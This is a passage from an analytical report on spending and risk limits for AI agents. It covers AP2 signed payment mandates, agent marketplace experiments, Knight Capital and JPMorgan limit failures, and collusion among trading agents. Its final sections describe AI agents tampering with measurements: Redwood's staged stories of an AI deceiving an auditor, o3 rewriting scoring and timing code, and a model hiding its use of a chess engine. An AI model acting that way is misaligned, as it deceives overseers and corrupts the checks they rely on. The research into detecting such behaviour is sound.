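Even if the operator had perfectly enforced a $5 limit, the agent could have rented a small server and flooded other people's machines from it. Most DN42 nodes are small rented servers, while the agent planned to scan "at 20 Gbps with redundancy and fail-over capacity". The harm to a volunteer depends on how much traffic reaches their machine, not on the operator's bill.

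DN42 already had rules for scanning. Lan Tian explains that many participants accept scans if whoever runs one announces it first, lets people opt out and keeps to a reasonable request rate. A limit on packets per second to each node would put a number on the last rule. The volunteers could measure that rate on their own machines, but it would not appear on the operator's AWS bill.

The bill also leaves out the time volunteers spent reading the agent's requests, working out whether it was a scam or an attack, and deciding what to do about it. Some of them plainly enjoyed themselves, and Lan Tian filed the post under "Fun", so not every hour was a loss. But they had not offered to supervise somebody else's agent. They banned it and adopted a rule that only real people may take part. The operator concluded that "next time a better agent is needed", but the rule also shuts out anyone with a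 better-behaved agent.

The ledger agent caused a similar unlisted effect inside the company that ran it. It could write directly to the billing databases, and its repeated corrections disrupted live transactions. A $1,000 cap would have allowed about 300 calls, and a single call could have altered a customer's record.

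## Signed spending limits for shopping agents

When an agent buys something at a fixed price, the seller states the amount before anyone pays, so a spending limit can avoid the billing delay that affects cloud services. Google designed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for purchases by AI agents, around this kind of sale. The user signs limits in advance, and the companies handling the sale check the purchase against them. Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and has since passed the work of standardising it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for sign-in technology.

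AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which text on a web page or in a message hijacks an agent. It therefore treats every language model involved in a purchase as a possible attacker and requires ordinary code to do all the checking.

### One unattended purchase

The documentation includes sample data for buying a pair of limited-edition sneakers while the user is away. The example relies on mandates, which are digitally signed documents that authorise an agent to act. A mandate is open while it contains only conditions, and closed once it refers to a specific purchase.

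1. The shopping agent drafts two open mandates. The checkout mandate names the sneakers, a quantity of one and one permitted shop. The payment mandate allows that shop to receive up to $200.
2. A "trusted surface", which is a screen that no language model controls, shows both drafts to the user. The user approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the surface signs them. They expire after an hour and contain the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them. The user can now leave.
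3. The agent fills a cart, and the shop returns a signed checkout listing one pair at $199. The agent writes closed mandates for this cart and this payment and signs them with its own key. Both contain a hash of the checkout, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the items or the price.
4. The agent sends the payment mandates to the credential provider, such as a digital wallet company. The provider checks the $199 against the user's conditions and issues a payment token for this purchase. The card network may check it as well.
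5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the shop, which checks the cart against the user's conditions and requests the money. The shop's payment processor checks that the payment belongs to this cart.
6. The processor sends a signed payment receipt to the agent, the credential provider and the network. The shop sends the agent a signed checkout receipt.

If a shop doesn't recognise one of the conditions, it must treat that condition as failed. It can then ask the user to come back and approve the purchase directly.

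AP2's core specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, allows one company to play several of these roles. A large retailer could be the shop, the wallet and the processor. The six steps would then give the user fewer independent checks than if separate companies played those roles.

### What the user can limit

| Condition | What it restricts | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed merchants | Which shops the agent may buy from | Shop |
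| Line items | Products and quantities | Shop |
| Amount range | The size of each payment | Credential provider, network |
| Budget | The total of all payments under the mandate | Credential provider, network |
| Agent recurrence | How often the agent may pay, and how many times | Credential provider, network |
| Allowed payees | Who may receive the money | Credential provider, network |
| Allowed payment instruments | Which cards or accounts the agent may use | Credential provider, network |
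| Allowed initiation services | Which companies may start a bank payment | Credential provider, network |
| Execution date | The dates on which payment may happen | Credential provider, network |
| Reference | Which checkout mandate the payment belongs to | Credential provider, network |

Only the budget is an outcome-level limit on dollars. The amount range caps each payment separately, like Brooker's $500 refund rule, and most of the other conditions are also closer to action-level permissions. The line-item condition requires the cart to contain exactly the approved products in the approved quantities, which stops a shop from adding a $20 warranty as a separate item. But a user who wants "running shoes under $200" has to either approve a list of product codes or leave the choice of product unrestricted.

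Developers can add a new condition if they define how to test it. Shops must reject conditions they don't recognise, so a new one is of little use until many shops adopt it.

### Totals across several purchases

AP2 enforces a total for repeat purchases if the user sets a budget. Suppose an agent may reorder coffee once a month, up to 12 times, for at most $100 per order. Those limits allow it to spend $1,200. If the user also sets a budget of $1,000, the credential provider must add each approved payment to a running total and refuse the eleventh $100 order.

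That total covers a single mandate. A user who signs two mandates, each with a $1,000 budget, has authorised $2,000. If one mandate allows cards from two wallet companies, each company may see only its own payments, and the specification gives no procedure for combining their totals.

Protection is weaker for a mandate that the user meant for a single purchase. The agent must not present it again without a receipt showing that the previous attempt failed. This makes the agent responsible for preventing its own misconduct, although AP2 treats it as a possible attacker. Credential providers, networks and processors may reject overlapping mandates, but they don't have to. A hijacked agent could use the sneaker mandate for five $199 purchases within the hour, each under the $200 limit, and spend $995.

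The documentation suggests a safeguard in which ordinary code guards the agent's signing key and checks every closed mandate before signing it. This should work, but the user must then rely on the agent's developer. The documentation also claims that checking the conditions strictly limits the financial damage a bad decision can do. For single purchases, that is true only if somebody counts how often the agent uses the mandate.

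The current version also allows a hundredfold error. Payment amounts are in cents, so $199 appears as 19900. The amount range is also defined in cents, but its example has a maximum of 100.50. The budget's definition gives no unit, and its example has a maximum of 1000.00. If one company's software writes a $200 budget as 20000 and another's reads the number as dollars, the limit becomes $20,000.

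### Why money is easy to measure

These faults can be fixed, and spending is unusually easy to measure. Every dollar that leaves the user's account goes to someone with their own reasons to count it. The shop wants its full $199 and will notice if less arrives. The card issuer doesn't want to pay out more than the user authorised. If the agent tells the user that it spent only $150, the shop's and the issuer's records will both show that this is false. When an agent deletes workloads, nobody receives them and records the amount.

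The shop has an interest in reporting the amount accurately, but it is less reliable at checking the user's conditions because it earns nothing if it rejects the cart. AP2 partly compensates by having the credential provider check the amount separately. The signed mandates also serve as evidence in a dispute, so a shop that ignores the conditions leaves a record of it.

Nobody in this arrangement records whether $199 was a good price. The shop may know it wasn't, but has no reason to say so.

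### What a valid mandate leaves open

If another shop sells the same sneakers for $120, the user has overpaid by $79, even though every signature is valid. AP2 acknowledges that a manipulated agent may make bad purchases, and relies on the spending limit to contain the loss.

The agent may also accept obligations that continue after the payment. The sample checkout includes a shipping policy and a 30-day return policy, but none of the available conditions tests them. An agent could buy goods that the user can't return, or accept a $1 trial that turns into a subscription at $40 a month. As with the procurement agent's three-year lease, blocking the later payments might not cancel the debt.

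AP2 also only partly protects personal data. It keeps card details away from the shopping agent and has the agent show each checker only the conditions that checker needs. This usually hides the user's maximum price from the shop, unless the shop also processes its own payments. But AP2 doesn't govern what the agent says while shopping. The agent might explain that the user needs the shoes for a medical condition, or reveal the maximum price. In a trial at Anthropic, an agent looking for a bicycle wrote in a public post that it had up to $100 to spend.

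### What agents obtain within a budget

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) studied the quality of agents' purchases in a simulated market built at Microsoft. Assistant agents represented synthetic customers, and service agents represented synthetic businesses, such as Mexican restaurants and building contractors. An assistant could search, exchange messages, receive proposals and pay. At the start, it didn't know which businesses could meet the customer's request or what they charged, and the businesses didn't know the customer's budget or preferences.

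The best models came close to the greatest possible benefit for customers, but only when the search tool worked ideally, and their results worsened sharply as the market grew. Every model also strongly favoured the first proposal it received, which gave response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. A spending limit allows an overpriced first offer as long as the price is within the limit, so sellers would do better to invest in speed than in quality. The tested models date from 2025, and newer ones may compare offers more thoroughly.

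In Anthropic's Project Vend (2025), the company's model Claude ran a small shop in the office and bargained poorly as a seller. Employees talked it into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. A shop can lose money this way even if every purchase it makes is within budget.

The strongest evidence about bargains comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), in which agents bought and sold real belongings on behalf of 69 employees. Claude interviewed each person for less than 10 minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each agent then had $100 to spend and negotiated in an office chat channel, without a human approving any deal. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods.

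Anthropic ran the market four times, and only one run counted. In that run and one other, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The results below compare the same people and items across runs.

| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more |
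| Price received when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price paid when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Average fairness rating, where 4 means fair to both sides | 4.05 for Opus, 4.06 for Haiku |

The median item cost $12, so a difference of about $2.50 is substantial. In one case, the same buyer bought the same broken bicycle from the same seller in two runs, paying $38 when Haiku represented the seller and $65 when Opus did. Both prices were within the buyer's $100 budget, so a spending limit would not have flagged the extra $27.

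People with the weaker agent mostly did not notice their disadvantage. Before learning which run was real, participants saw their results from all four and ranked them. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. Random choices would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. The sample is too small to rule out a modest preference for Opus, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that its better models are worth paying for. An ordinary shopper, who sees only one result instead of four, would have even less chance of spotting a bad deal.

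Telling agents to bargain aggressively didn't help much either. Aggressive buyers did not pay significantly less. Aggressive sellers received about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from the higher asking prices their owners had set.

Other results had little to do with price. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Two agents arranged for one employee to spend a day with another's dog, free of charge, and the employees kept the appointment. They were happy to do so, but under a spending limit, committing a day of someone's time would have counted as $0.

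### A legal entity with its own assets

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a broader limit that would cover debts as well as payments. People could set up an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans would own and AI systems would run. Like an ordinary company, it could own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued. Its owners would normally risk only the money they invested in it.

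An AI manager would hold the A-corp's master key and issue narrower credentials to other agents, such as permission to make purchases of up to $100. A public registry would list the human owners and could state each agent's authority, including the largest obligation it may take on. A seller could check the registry before agreeing to a contract. Anything an agent did with a valid credential would legally count as the A-corp's act, so the A-corp could not escape a bad deal by blaming the agent.

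An A-corp would protect its owner from some of the obligations that AP2 leaves open. If an A-corp with $500 signs a $5,000 contract and can't pay, the owner ordinarily loses at most $500. The seller bears the other $4,500, although it could have checked the registry or asked for a deposit.

Arbel and colleagues also expect the arrangement to deter AI systems directly. An agent needs money and computing power to pursue almost any goal, so an AI manager would have reason to avoid lawsuits that drain the A-corp's assets. They offer an interactive simulation, in which language models adapt to changing payoffs, as evidence that the models respond to legal penalties. The simulation does not show that a deployed agent would restrain itself to avoid a lawsuit.

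### The judgment-proof problem

Even an agent that responds perfectly to penalties can lose only what the A-corp owns. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this difficulty in 1986 as the judgment-proof problem: someone who can't pay for all the harm they might cause has too little reason to prevent it. If an accident has probability p and causes harm H, and the responsible party has assets A, then

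expected payment = p × min(A, H).

Once the harm exceeds the assets, any further harm costs the responsible party nothing.

Suppose an A-corp with $10,000 operates delivery drones, which have a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 million injury. Better maintenance would cost $2,000 a year and halve that chance, preventing $5,000 of expected harm a year, so it is worth buying. But the A-corp itself would save only 0.5% of $10,000, or $50 a year, so it has no financial reason to buy it. It would need assets of at least $400,000 before the maintenance paid for itself.

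The A-corp also has too much incentive to operate the drones at all. Without the maintenance, the drones cause $10,000 of expected harm a year, of which the A-corp expects to pay $100. A service that earns $1,000 a year before accident costs therefore looks profitable to the A-corp, even though its expected harm is ten times what it earns.

Arbel and colleagues reply that limited liability does not always protect the owner. Courts can hold owners personally liable if they gave the company too little capital, mixed its money with their own or used it for fraud. Owners are also liable for harm they ordered. These rules help if a court applies them and the owner has enough money, but a user who puts $10,000 into an A-corp may not have $1 million either.

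They also argue that making owners pay deters nothing if the owners could not practicably have prevented the harm. But owners still decide whether to run the A-corp at all and how much money to leave in it. An owner who regularly withdraws the profits reduces both their own risk and the money available to victims.

Trading partners can avoid an A-corp that has too little money, but a pedestrian hit by its drone has no such choice. Arbel and colleagues recognise this, and want the law eventually to require registration for AI agents that act in public. Registration would tell the pedestrian whom to sue, but would not add to the $10,000. Arbel and colleagues would consider unlimited liability if experience shows that owners need to bear more of the cost.

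Compulsory insurance would go further. An insurer responsible for the full $1 million would have to charge about $10,000 a year without the maintenance and $5,000 with it, before its own costs and profit. The A-corp would then save a net $3,000 a year by paying for maintenance. The insurer would also have a financial reason to measure the danger. But it would have to verify the maintenance and estimate accident rates for agents with hardly any accident history.

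## Trading limits at Knight Capital and JPMorgan

Financial firms limited the outcomes of automated trading programs well before language-model agents existed. They typically cap the size of a position, which is how much of an asset the firm owns or owes, or the money the firm could lose on it. In 2012, both types of limit failed at large US firms, and official investigators documented the failures in unusual detail.

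### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its order router, a program that splits customers' orders and sends the pieces to exchanges, malfunctioned for about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. The main record is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets.

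The fault began years earlier. The router contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A counter tracked how many shares Power Peg had traded so that the function would stop once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012 Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. On 1 August seven servers handled the new orders correctly, while the eighth ran Power Peg. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending orders to the exchanges after it had filled the customers' orders.

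The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it didn't own.

Between 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the trouble started, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

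### A limit that stopped nothing

Knight already had a limit that covered this situation. When its systems couldn't match a trade to a customer's order, they put the shares in the 33 Account, which had a $2 million position limit. The unwanted shares piled up there, and senior staff noticed them when the market opened. But Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop the router.

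The two sets of positions add up to $6.65 billion, so they grew by an average of $2.5 million a second. At that rate, the account would have passed its limit in less than a second. By the end, the positions were more than 3,000 times the limit.

Knight relied on people watching a screen that showed positions only after the trades had happened and fell behind when trading was heavy. The screen sent no alerts and didn't display the limits, so the person watching had to remember that this account's limit was $2 million. The account also mixed positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from.

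By the overshoot formula from the cloud cases, an automatic stop that took ten seconds to read the position and halt the router would have limited the overshoot to about $25 million. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions, so at the same rate it would have lost about $1.7 million on the smaller position. Knight had the technology to do this, since some strategies in one of its trading groups shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits.

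An automatic stop would also have needed to count orders still waiting at the exchanges, which Knight's limits for its trading groups left out. If a position has reached $1.9 million and another $5 million of orders is waiting, halting the router at $2 million may be too late unless the stop also cancels those orders. Reservations like those in *Agent libOS* would avoid this problem.

### The Market Access Rule

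The SEC had adopted a rule against this kind of failure, Rule 15c3-5 (the Market Access Rule), in November 2010. It was a response to brokers who let customers trade under the brokers' own exchange identifiers. This allowed a hedge fund's program to send orders straight to an exchange, and some brokers applied no checks because they trusted the customer to have its own. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it has sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

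The rule requires brokers to check orders before they reach the market. A broker must block any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a pre-set credit or capital threshold. It must also block orders that look like mistakes, such as duplicates. The broker must review these controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

The broker must also keep "direct and exclusive control" of the checks, so a customer cannot raise its own threshold. The SEC argued that a customer in charge of the controls "would be policing itself", whereas the broker bears the immediate financial risk of every order. Brokers may use software written by other companies, as long as they control the settings themselves.

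Several firms objected that the broker closest to the end customer often knows more about that customer. The SEC partly agreed and let brokers delegate some regulatory checks, such as whether an investment suits the customer, to another registered broker. But the broker providing the access had to keep control of the financial thresholds.

This separates the measurer from the trader only when the trader is a customer. When a broker's own router fails, the broker is policing itself, and the rule relies on the broker's fear of losing its own capital. That fear wasn't enough at Knight, where compliance staff listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but never considered what a faulty router might do. In October 2011 Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk accidentally used test data in the live market. The firm fixed that system without asking whether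 others could also send mistaken orders.

Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, lists recent failings at other firms. Some set thresholds that are unreasonable for their business, or let an exchange choose the thresholds. Others run several separate controls but never consider them together. Some have no procedures for restoring a limit after temporarily raising it.

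### Value at risk

Knight's limit applied to a quantity that software can count, whereas the limit that failed at JPMorgan, the largest US bank, depended on a statistical model. The bank's Chief Investment Office managed about $350 billion of excess deposits. Its London traders also ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts that work much like insurance against companies failing to pay their debts. The press called the trader behind the portfolio's enormous trades the "London Whale". These traders were people, but the same type of limit can apply to an automated trader.

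The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). One of the office's main limits was on value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose over a fixed period at a given level of confidence. If L is the loss over one day, the 95% value at risk is the amount v for which

P(L > v) = 5%.

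A value at risk of $95 million means the bank expects to lose more than that amount on about one trading day in 20, but it doesn't measure how much more.

The bank has to estimate v because it doesn't appear in the accounts. JPMorgan calculated what its current positions would have gained or lost under the market movements of each of the previous 264 trading days, then averaged the worst 33 results. Those results are the worst 12.5%, but their average is roughly the 95% figure if daily results follow a normal distribution, because both are about 1.65 standard deviations. The estimate also assumes that the coming day will resemble the past year.

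### A new model for an office over its limit

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office had a value-at-risk limit of $95 million. Its measured value-at-risk was $88 million on 9 January 2012. A week later it exceeded the limit, which also pushed the whole bank above its own limit of $125 million for four days.

On 23 January, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and its chief risk officer approved a temporary increase in the bank's limit to $140 million rather than order the office to shrink the portfolio. According to the email requesting their approval, a new model would soon cut the office's reading by 44%.

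The traders' manager had commissioned this model from Patrick Hagan, an analyst who worked with them. Hagan had never designed a value-at-risk model and later told investigators that he had felt rushed. The bank's reviewers found several problems but approved the model on 30 January, before anyone had fixed them. The office's reading immediately fell from $132 million to $66 million, although the positions were the same.

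There was a reasonable argument for a new model. Losses should exceed a 95% value at risk on about 12 or 13 days a year, but Hagan said they hadn't exceeded the bank's figure once in the previous year, which suggests the old model overstated the risk. That argument doesn't justify letting the traders' own analyst replace the model while they were over the limit, or leaving the limit at $95 million afterwards. If the bank had halved the limit when the new model halved the value at risk, the limit would have been $47.5 million and the office would still have been in breach.

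The traders then bought many more contracts. The portfolio's net notional value, the face value of its contracts after offsetting opposite positions, rose from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion at the end of March. The two models produced very different estimates of the office's risk over this period.

| | 27 January | 6 April |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | $132 million | $192 million |
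| New model | $66 million | $68 million |
| Regular limit | $95 million | $95 million |

JPMorgan had considered lowering the limit to $70 million, but the April reading would have been within that limit too. The bank abandoned the new model in May, after finding that Hagan had been entering data into spreadsheets by hand and that the calculations contained errors. One error had probably halved the model's estimate of how much prices varied.

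The traders had strong reasons to dispute the bank's models. In January the head trader estimated that shrinking the portfolio would cost $590 million if the bank's standard model set the capital requirement, but as little as $100 million if the office's own model did.

The traders also influenced the reported losses. They had valued their contracts near the midpoint of the range of market prices, but in late January they began choosing more favourable prices within it. By 16 March they had reported losses of $161 million for the year, while midpoint prices would have given $593 million. As with purchases under AP2, the other parties to the trades had their own reasons to get the number right. These banks and funds valued the same contracts differently, which led to disputes over as much as $690 million of collateral. JPMorgan then made the office use independent prices.

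The portfolio's reported losses reached $719 million by the end of March, $2 billion in May and $4.4 billion by the end of June. The office broke its risk limits and advisories more than 330 times between January and April. In February the bank used another measure to estimate that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in an extremely bad year, and one of the office's risk managers dismissed the figures as "garbage".

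Knight's case shows that a limit must trigger an automatic stop, because people watched the positions grow and couldn't halt them in time. JPMorgan's case shows that whoever is subject to the limit must not choose how it is measured. An automatic stop at $95 million would have blocked new risk in mid-January but done nothing after 30 January, when the reading was $66 million. AI agents must not choose how their limits are measured either, because some have tampered with their own scores.

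The second condition can be easier to meet when the limit is on a simpler variable. JPMorgan's investment bank limited how much of any one type of credit derivative it could hold, but the Chief Investment Office had no such limits. This kind of limit is crude, because a contract that offsets another risk counts the same as one that adds to it, but a trader can't halve the size of a position by changing a model.

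### When every firm is within its limits

These limits were mainly meant to protect the firm that set them, but Knight's trades also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the trading while prices moved by more than 10%, so some investors got worse prices than they should have and others got better ones. A working $2 million limit would have prevented most of this because one firm was responsible. But a market can also malfunction when every firm stays within its limits.

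In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US stock prices fell by more than 5% within minutes and recovered shortly afterwards. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) cites the crash as a case in which algorithmic trading made a fall in prices worse.

As a simplified example, suppose 100 firms each allow their trading programs to sell up to $10 million of shares an hour, every program sells its full allowance when the market drops by 1%, and each $10 million sale lowers prices by 0.05%. A 1% drop then triggers $1 billion of sales, which lower prices by another 5%, even though each firm obeys its limit and causes only 0.05 percentage points of the fall.

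Automatic stops can make such a crash worse. A program that stops trading when prices move too fast protects its owner but also removes a potential buyer. Many automated traders withdrew this way during the flash crash, leaving fewer buyers for those still selling.

Using the same AI model in many firms increases the danger. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that agents running the same model may share errors, and that a market able to cope with random mistakes may not cope with simultaneous ones. Suppose each of 100 agents has a 1% chance per day of wrongly selling everything it holds. If their errors are independent, an average of one agent does so each day, and the market can probably absorb the sale. If they all make the same errors, all 100 sell at once on about one day in 100, and none do on the other days. Each firm would see the same error rate in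 both cases, so it couldn't detect the difference by testing its own agent.

### Trading agents that learn to collude

Agents can also harm a market by trading too cautiously. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which several speculators know what an asset is worth and the other participants don't. A large order moves the price and reveals some of this information. If all the speculators keep their orders small, they make more money together, but each one could gain by trading a little more than the rest, so competition should push them to place larger orders.

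Dou and colleagues gave each speculator a simple reinforcement-learning algorithm. The algorithms couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate, but they still earned more than they would have under competition. The market became less liquid, and prices reflected the asset's true value less accurately.

This happened in two ways. When there was little random trading and prices were relatively inefficient, the algorithms learned to punish each other. If the price moved far from its usual level, which suggested that one of them had traded too aggressively, they all traded aggressively for a while and everyone's profits fell. In other conditions, they held back because of a flaw in how they learned. An aggressive order sometimes loses money through bad luck, and the algorithm may then abandon that strategy without learning that it is profitable on average. Cautious strategies have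 steadier results, so the algorithms keep using them. The simulation shows that this can happen, but it used identical, very basic algorithms for all the speculators, so it doesn't show how common this is in real markets.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion requires an agreement. This matters in court because competition law mainly targets agreements, but the other investors lose the same amount of money with or without one.

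A firm's own risk limits are unlikely to detect this behaviour. In a version of the market with two speculators, each places orders 25% smaller under a perfect cartel than under competition and earns 12.5% more profit. The smaller orders make both firms look safer on any measure of position size.

Even accurate data on prices and profits may not reveal why prices are high. Tran and Yu (2026) found this in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, an experiment with small language models that set prices. They trained one model against a rival that copied its last price, and it learned to keep its price high. They trained another against a rival that often undercut it, and it learned to match the cuts. When they paired each model with a copy of itself, both pairs charged about twice their costs and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit.

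Tran and Yu tested whether anything was holding these prices up by copying each running market and forcing one seller in the copy to cut its price by 10% for one round. In the first pair, the other seller didn't react, so the cut was profitable. In the second pair, the other seller matched the cut, which made it unprofitable. Only the second pair was enforcing a cartel, and only four of the nine training runs of this type produced such a pair. A regulator might break up the first pair's high prices by introducing one seller willing to undercut them, but the second pair would respond by cutting its own prices.

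Tran and Yu also tested larger models that they hadn't trained for the task. None of the models acting as traders punished a rival unless instructed to. Among the models setting prices, only OpenAI's GPT-5.2 punished a rival without being instructed to, and it reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions. More capable models may behave differently.

### Circuit breakers

US stock exchanges introduced circuit breakers, which are limits on the state of the market as a whole, after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rules, if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, all US stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes. They stop for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%, although neither pause applies in the last 35 minutes of the day. A 20% fall ends trading until the next day.

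This arrangement meets both conditions that Knight and JPMorgan did not. The halt is automatic, and no trading firm decides how to calculate the index. The halt also covers firms that have done nothing wrong, which is necessary if the harm comes from many acceptable trades. During the pause, people can check whether the fall reflects real news, and buyers have time to return.

The threshold for a halt still has to suit the danger. In 2010 the lowest threshold for halting the whole market was a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, and the flash crash reversed before reaching it. Regulators later lowered the thresholds and added a faster control for individual stocks, called limit up-limit down. It blocks trades at prices too far from the stock's average over the previous five minutes, and pauses trading if the price stays at the edge of the permitted range. Halts also hurt investors who need cash,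 because they can't sell. Some investors may rush to sell when they think a halt is close, which pushes prices down further.

Circuit breakers work because most trades pass through exchanges that can refuse them. AI agents that rent servers, buy goods and send messages have no equivalent point through which all their actions pass. A provider such as AWS could halt every agent on its service, but it couldn't see what those agents were doing elsewhere.

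Circuit breakers also don't help against collusion, which can keep prices wrong for years without any sudden fall. Detecting collusion would require an estimate of prices or profits under competition. Tran and Yu could calculate this exactly because they designed the market, and they could copy the market to test whether agents punished a seller for cutting its price. For agents already trading in a real market, they suggest running the test in a replica or comparing how similar markets respond when one seller cuts its price.

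## Agents that change the reading instead of the result

In January 2012, a new model for calculating risk brought JPMorgan's traders back within their limit, although they had not reduced their positions. An AI agent that has to keep a number within bounds can similarly either change the conditions that the number measures or alter the reading itself.

### When changing the number is cheaper

Suppose the procurement agent holds 26 servers under a limit of 20, and the company counts servers from a list that the agent keeps. The agent can release six servers or leave six off the list. Say each server earns it 10 points of reward, altering the list costs 5 points of effort, and getting caught costs 200. If the agent is n servers over the limit and has a probability q of getting caught, altering the list is cheaper when

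5 + 200q < 10n.

If q is 10%, the left side is 25, so the agent does better by releasing servers when it is two over the limit and by altering the list when it is three or more over. Lowering the limit from 20 to 15 raises n from 6 to 11 but hardly changes the effort of altering the list. A stricter limit therefore makes tampering more attractive unless the company also improves its measurement. Tampering also becomes more attractive when the agent is more skilful. If q falls to 2%, the left side is 9, and the agent does better by altering the list even when it is only one server over.

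An agent can end up tampering without making this calculation. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour was rewarded, and if the reward depends on the reading, the agent gets the same reward for a false reading as for a true one.

### Tampering, error and false reports

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) uses the term measurement tampering for cases where an AI system subverts several measurements so that an outcome looks good when it isn't. The idea applies equally to a limit with a single reading. Measurement tampering is one kind of reward hacking, which means passing a task's checks while violating its purpose.

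An honest error is a wrong reading that the agent did not cause. In June 2026, users of OpenAI's coding agent Codex saw their usage allowances disappear, sometimes after one message. Huxiu's *Codex额度异常消耗致48小时内两次重置，OpenAI修复并发放重置卡* (2026) reports that OpenAI found several overlapping faults. Some had caused real extra usage, while others were counting errors, such as background traffic from automatic code reviews appearing under the wrong model. Errors like these make tampering somewhat harder to detect, because an owner who sees a strange number will reasonably suspect a bug.

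If an agent misreports a result but leaves the instruments alone, the owner can ignore the report and use the instruments to check the result. Tampering with the instruments is worse because it corrupts that check.

An agent may also have misread the rule. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that a test would measure its own ability at chess. The model used a chess program in all 20 games and never disclosed this. When Hoang defined "your own ability" as the model's own reasoning, the model used the program in none of five games. The definition seems to have clarified the rule, but that doesn't excuse the model's failure to disclose that it had used the program.

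### Redwood's staged examples

Roger and colleagues at the research group Redwood Research staged examples of tampering to test ways of detecting it, instead of training a model to tamper. They built four datasets in which each example had several yes-or-no measurements and a true answer, which they withheld from the detectors during training. In a simple, trusted part of each dataset, the measurements always matched the true answer. In the rest, the measurements were sometimes all "yes" when the true answer was "no".

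One dataset consists of stories in which an AI has to earn a set profit by a deadline. An auditor checks for the money by looking at the bank's website, calling the bank and analysing the transactions. In some stories the AI plans to earn the money, and in others it plans to deceive the auditor. GPT-4 wrote the stories and judged what the auditor would find. All three checks passed in 29% of the training stories, but the profit was real in only 16% of the training stories, so 45% of the audits that passed were wrong. That share reflects how the researchers built the dataset and doesn't measure how often real agents deceive auditors.

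The detectors started from a language model trained to predict the measurements, in the hope that a model that correctly predicts a successful deception must represent the deception internally, where a detector could find it. One method learned from examples in which the measurements disagreed, which can happen when tampering fails. It did best on the profit stories but was far from perfect, and some simpler methods ranked false successes above real ones.

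On a dataset of computer programs, the simple methods beat the new ones. A false success in this dataset was a wrong program that passed all its tests. For example, an adding function that only doubles its first number would pass if tested on 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. Nobody altered the tests, so these false successes are closer to a gap in the measurement than to tampering.

### Models that altered their own scores

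Two years later, researchers were finding real examples in ordinary capability tests. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes how OpenAI's o3 sometimes altered the way its work was timed or scored during programming and AI research tasks. When asked to write a fast program, o3 returned an answer that the scoring system had already worked out and tampered with the timing so that its program appeared to take almost no time. In another task, it changed the scoring code to give every solution full marks.

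METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on a broad set of software tasks called HCAST. The behaviour was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of about 30%. On one RE-Bench task, every run eventually involved it. The model could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which may have given it the idea of bypassing the function and made that easier to do. But the RE-Bench tasks were also harder and used different supporting software, so METR could not isolate the cause.

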